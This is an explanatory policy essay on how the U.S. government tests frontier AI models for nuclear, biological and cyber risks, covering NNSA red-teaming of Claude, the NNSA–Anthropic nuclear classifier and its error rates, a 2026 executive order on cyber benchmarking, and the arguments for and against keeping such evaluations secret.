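In an October 2024 national security memorandum (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents), President Biden divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. NIST's center for testing frontier models was to lead voluntary unclassified testing, "not including nuclear risk." He assigned testing for nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department, which was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its agency for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation.

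Biden gave the department 120 days to seek to develop a way of testing models quickly and systematically. The plan included:

- computers for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use restricted data
- automated evaluations, with regular updates
- an interface for people to attack the models by hand
- legal and technical means of moving a company's model onto those computers quickly

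The department then had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. It was to test the model as it came and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its abilities. The second test matters because someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can also train it further.

Biden also wanted a yearly report with the findings, any corrective action needed and a "concise statement regarding the adequacy of the science-based tools and methods." The NNSA would have had to assess its own tests as well as the models, but only the president and other officials would have seen the result. The NSA had a similar 120-day deadline for testing offensive cyber capabilities. Agencies were to send their results to NIST's center within 30 days.

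For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum called for a road map for future classified evaluations and a pilot project at the Energy Department. It directed the agencies to make sure nobody mistook the evaluations for weapons development. A secret laboratory that studies how well a machine can plan a biological attack could easily look like part of a weapons program to another government.

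All these deadlines fell after Biden left office, and no version of the yearly reports seems to be public. The division of labor has lasted longer, at least officially. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated overview, says the department leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing through the NNSA and coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats with other agencies. The department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) describes a separate agreement with NIST to collaborate on testing and safety research.

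### Claude in a top secret environment

The NNSA had started testing before the memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it to help develop weapons. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

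Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public therefore knows who tested which models, but not how many questions the testers asked, how they graded the answers or whether the newer model did better than the older one. An outside researcher can't learn much about nuclear evaluation from that.

### How a secret list became a filter

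In August 2025 Anthropic publicly announced the partnership's next product, a classifier. This program separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, much as a spam filter sorts email.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that a conversation was worrying, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, so neither users' conversations nor the NNSA's secrets had to be revealed. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

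The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test had more than 300 prompts. These figures are enough to work out roughly what was in it. If a fraction h of the prompts were worrying, all the errors were misses, so

0.052 × h = 0.038,

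and h is about 0.73. With exactly 300 prompts, the results would have been about as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because most people who discuss nuclear subjects are harmless. If 100 of a million such conversations were worrying and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would catch 95 of the worrying ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

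The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool that reviews flagged conversations in groups then correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

This is the best public example of classified knowledge becoming a tool that people without clearances can use. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. But the error rates measure how well the classifier recognizes a subject, not how much Claude knows about weapons. Another company could copy the procedure but would still need the NNSA to check whether the list contained the right signs.

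Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater." Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The *Progressive* case suggests one answer, since the government thought that public facts could be combined to reveal a secret. The NNSA's red-teaming might have shown whether Claude can combine them, but the results are secret, so the public can't tell whether the classifier protects against a real danger.

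### Laboratories as customers

The weapons laboratories also use AI models for their own research. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia work with industry, and notes that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with companies. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network.

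Classified testing, one of the aims of the 2024 memorandum, is easier when the model is already on a classified computer. But the NNSA said the Venado project was meant to speed up national security research, and a laboratory can use a model for years without measuring whether it would help a terrorist. A laboratory that relies on a company's model may also be slower to report embarrassing findings about it.

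Officials and companies want more of these partnerships. A June 2026 memorandum from President Trump called for closer ties between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Anthropic hopes to extend its work with the Energy Department as part of the Genesis Mission, and lists the nuclear classifier among their past projects. It isn't clear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude during the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

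The testing side has fewer results to show. In January the Frontier Model Forum still listed shared evaluation methods for nuclear security as something future work might produce.

### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 extended classified testing to the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for companies. The three agencies had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and so qualifies for government access before its wider release. They had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST, whose center had been developers' main point of contact for safety testing under Biden's memorandum.

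The benchmarking covers only hacking, so the order did nothing for tests of biological or nuclear knowledge. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but the order doesn't call for reports on whether their methods are any good. The 2024 memorandum did call for such reports, though only private ones.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told NIST's center to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, describes the instruction as a pause while agencies put the order into effect. The officials were worried about models that could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing was to continue internally. Some in the administration thought the order gave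 a new group work that the center was already doing.

Government judgments about models soon affected their availability. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the national security publication Lawfare, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order rules out a licensing requirement based on its own testing provisions, but the government has other powers.

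Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but wanted NIST's center to work alongside the NSA and keep publishing where possible. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models are covered.

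### What NIST's center has published since

The center published its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and its draft on measuring uplift in November, so the pause either ended quickly or never applied to everything. It does not seem to have published a report devoted to an American frontier model since June.

The July assessments make it harder to argue that all cyber results are too dangerous to publish. They left out working attacks, and readers could still learn a lot from the scores.

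### A secret framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not released the framework, its testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using it. According to Semafor, the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers.

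Later in August, the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026). By then the group Protect Democracy had requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed.

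In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered in practice because UK AISI had just spent 17 days without access to new American models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and the framework seems to have remained unpublished in early December.

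The secrecy therefore covers much more than test questions. Publishing the rules on which companies submit models, and for how long, would not help anyone attack a computer.

### The case for secrecy

A good test of weapons knowledge lists what a weapon-maker most needs to know and includes the answers, so publishing it could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Detailed results can be dangerous too, since a terrorist could use a table showing which model helps most with each step to choose a model. For nuclear weapons, testers have little legal choice but to keep such material secret.

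Leaked questions also ruin the measurement, and replacing them takes more time from a small number of cleared experts. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it without making it much safer.

Cyber tests can involve unpatched flaws, and the choice of tasks may reveal what the NSA can and cannot do. Semafor argues that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, "something you'd want to keep private anyway." On this view, the public loses little from the secrecy, because private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does and nobody can yet certify a model as safe.

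Secret work can also be good science. Los Alamos and Livermore have designed nuclear weapons within the same classified system for decades, and each lab's experts could criticize the other's work. Evaluators with security clearances can also use intelligence about what attackers are trying to do and what they lack, which should make their tests more valid than tests based on outsiders' guesses.

The case for hiding questions, answers and some results is strong, but it is weaker for cyber than for nuclear weapons, because cyber secrets usually stop being dangerous after a while. Once everyone has repaired a flaw, a test built on it is mostly harmless, and the government could publish it as an example of its methods. Nuclear design information can stay dangerous for as long as people can get the material for a weapon.

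### The case against it

Outsiders can find mistakes in public tests. Both July assessments of Chinese models are public, so anyone can see that they gave GLM-5.2 different scores on the same hacking benchmark. NIST published the whole calculation behind its ARIA index, so readers can see how averaging could hide a failed guardrail. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, its developers will have to find it themselves.

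The Federation of American Scientists' main objection to the order is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The federation thinks this weakens the framework's credibility even if the NSA does careful work.

Even a careful tester can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. Suppose the secret benchmark has 100 independent tasks, a model is covered if it solves at least 50, and a new model has a 55% chance of solving each one. The model should be covered, but about 13% of the time it will solve fewer than 50. With 400 tasks and the same 50% threshold, this error happens about 2% of the time. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA's test is more like the first or the second.

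It is also unclear whether 50% would be the right threshold. A tester needs some reason to think that models above it could do serious damage and models below it could not. Outsiders could examine that reasoning without seeing any of the tasks, but so far none of it is public.

Secrecy also keeps methods from spreading. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with the government may work for a few large developers, but smaller ones will need a clear process as their models improve. They want public thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and guidance on how developers should test for them. Both are especially urgent for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

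Semafor concedes that the public would not accept secret tests of medicines or car safety. The comparison is fair for test procedures but less fair for test tasks, because a published crash test does not teach anyone how to cause a crash. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thinks few people would object to the order's security measures in isolation.

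### Middle courses

The government could keep dangerous material secret and still publish enough for outsiders to judge its methods. The table compares some ways of doing this.

| Approach | What outsiders could check | What they would still have to trust | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public methods, secret tasks | How testers choose tasks, run models and grade answers | That the tasks are relevant and the testers followed the methods | AITE's withheld data |
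| Published error rates | How often the test gives the wrong answer | That the testers know the right answer | The NNSA and Anthropic classifier |
| Cleared outside reviewers | The reviewers' public conclusions | The reviewers | The proposal by the Federation of American Scientists |
| Related tests without secrets | Everything | That the results say something about the secret risk | The Frontier Model Forum's proposed nuclear security tests |

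Publishing methods is the easiest place to start, because NIST has already written drafts on benchmarks and uplift. The NSA could say which of the drafts' recommendations it follows. That would show whether the agency separates tuning from scoring, repeats its runs and searches for cheating, but not whether its tasks resemble real attacks.

Error rates would add more information, and the nuclear classifier shows that an agency can help publish them without revealing the underlying secrets. For a capability test, the NSA could report how often two graders disagree and how often repeated runs put the same model on different sides of the threshold. Readers could use these figures to identify an unreliable test, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

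Only someone who can see the tasks can check for that. The Federation of American Scientists would give the job to federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services after an outside assessment. The federation admits the extra step would take time and money.

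However, these centers are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for them, so a center that found the NSA's threshold badly wrong would be criticizing part of its sponsor. University researchers with clearances could join the review, and the reviewers could publish a short statement even when the agency disagreed with it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It responds to a different problem, that developers conduct their own evaluations or choose who does. Such a body might make private testing more trustworthy, but it would need clearances before it could help much with the NSA's testing.

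The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying whether AI makes it easier to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, instead of whether a model can explain how to design a weapon. This avoids some secrets, and it may also be the more useful question because material is the main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker. But many details of facility security are also secret, and a test on an invented facility might miss the weakness that matters at a real one.

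The agencies could also revive Biden's requirement for a yearly statement on whether their methods are adequate, and publish an unclassified version. That version could give the number of tasks, the error rates, the reasons for the threshold and the reviewers' objections, none of which would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.
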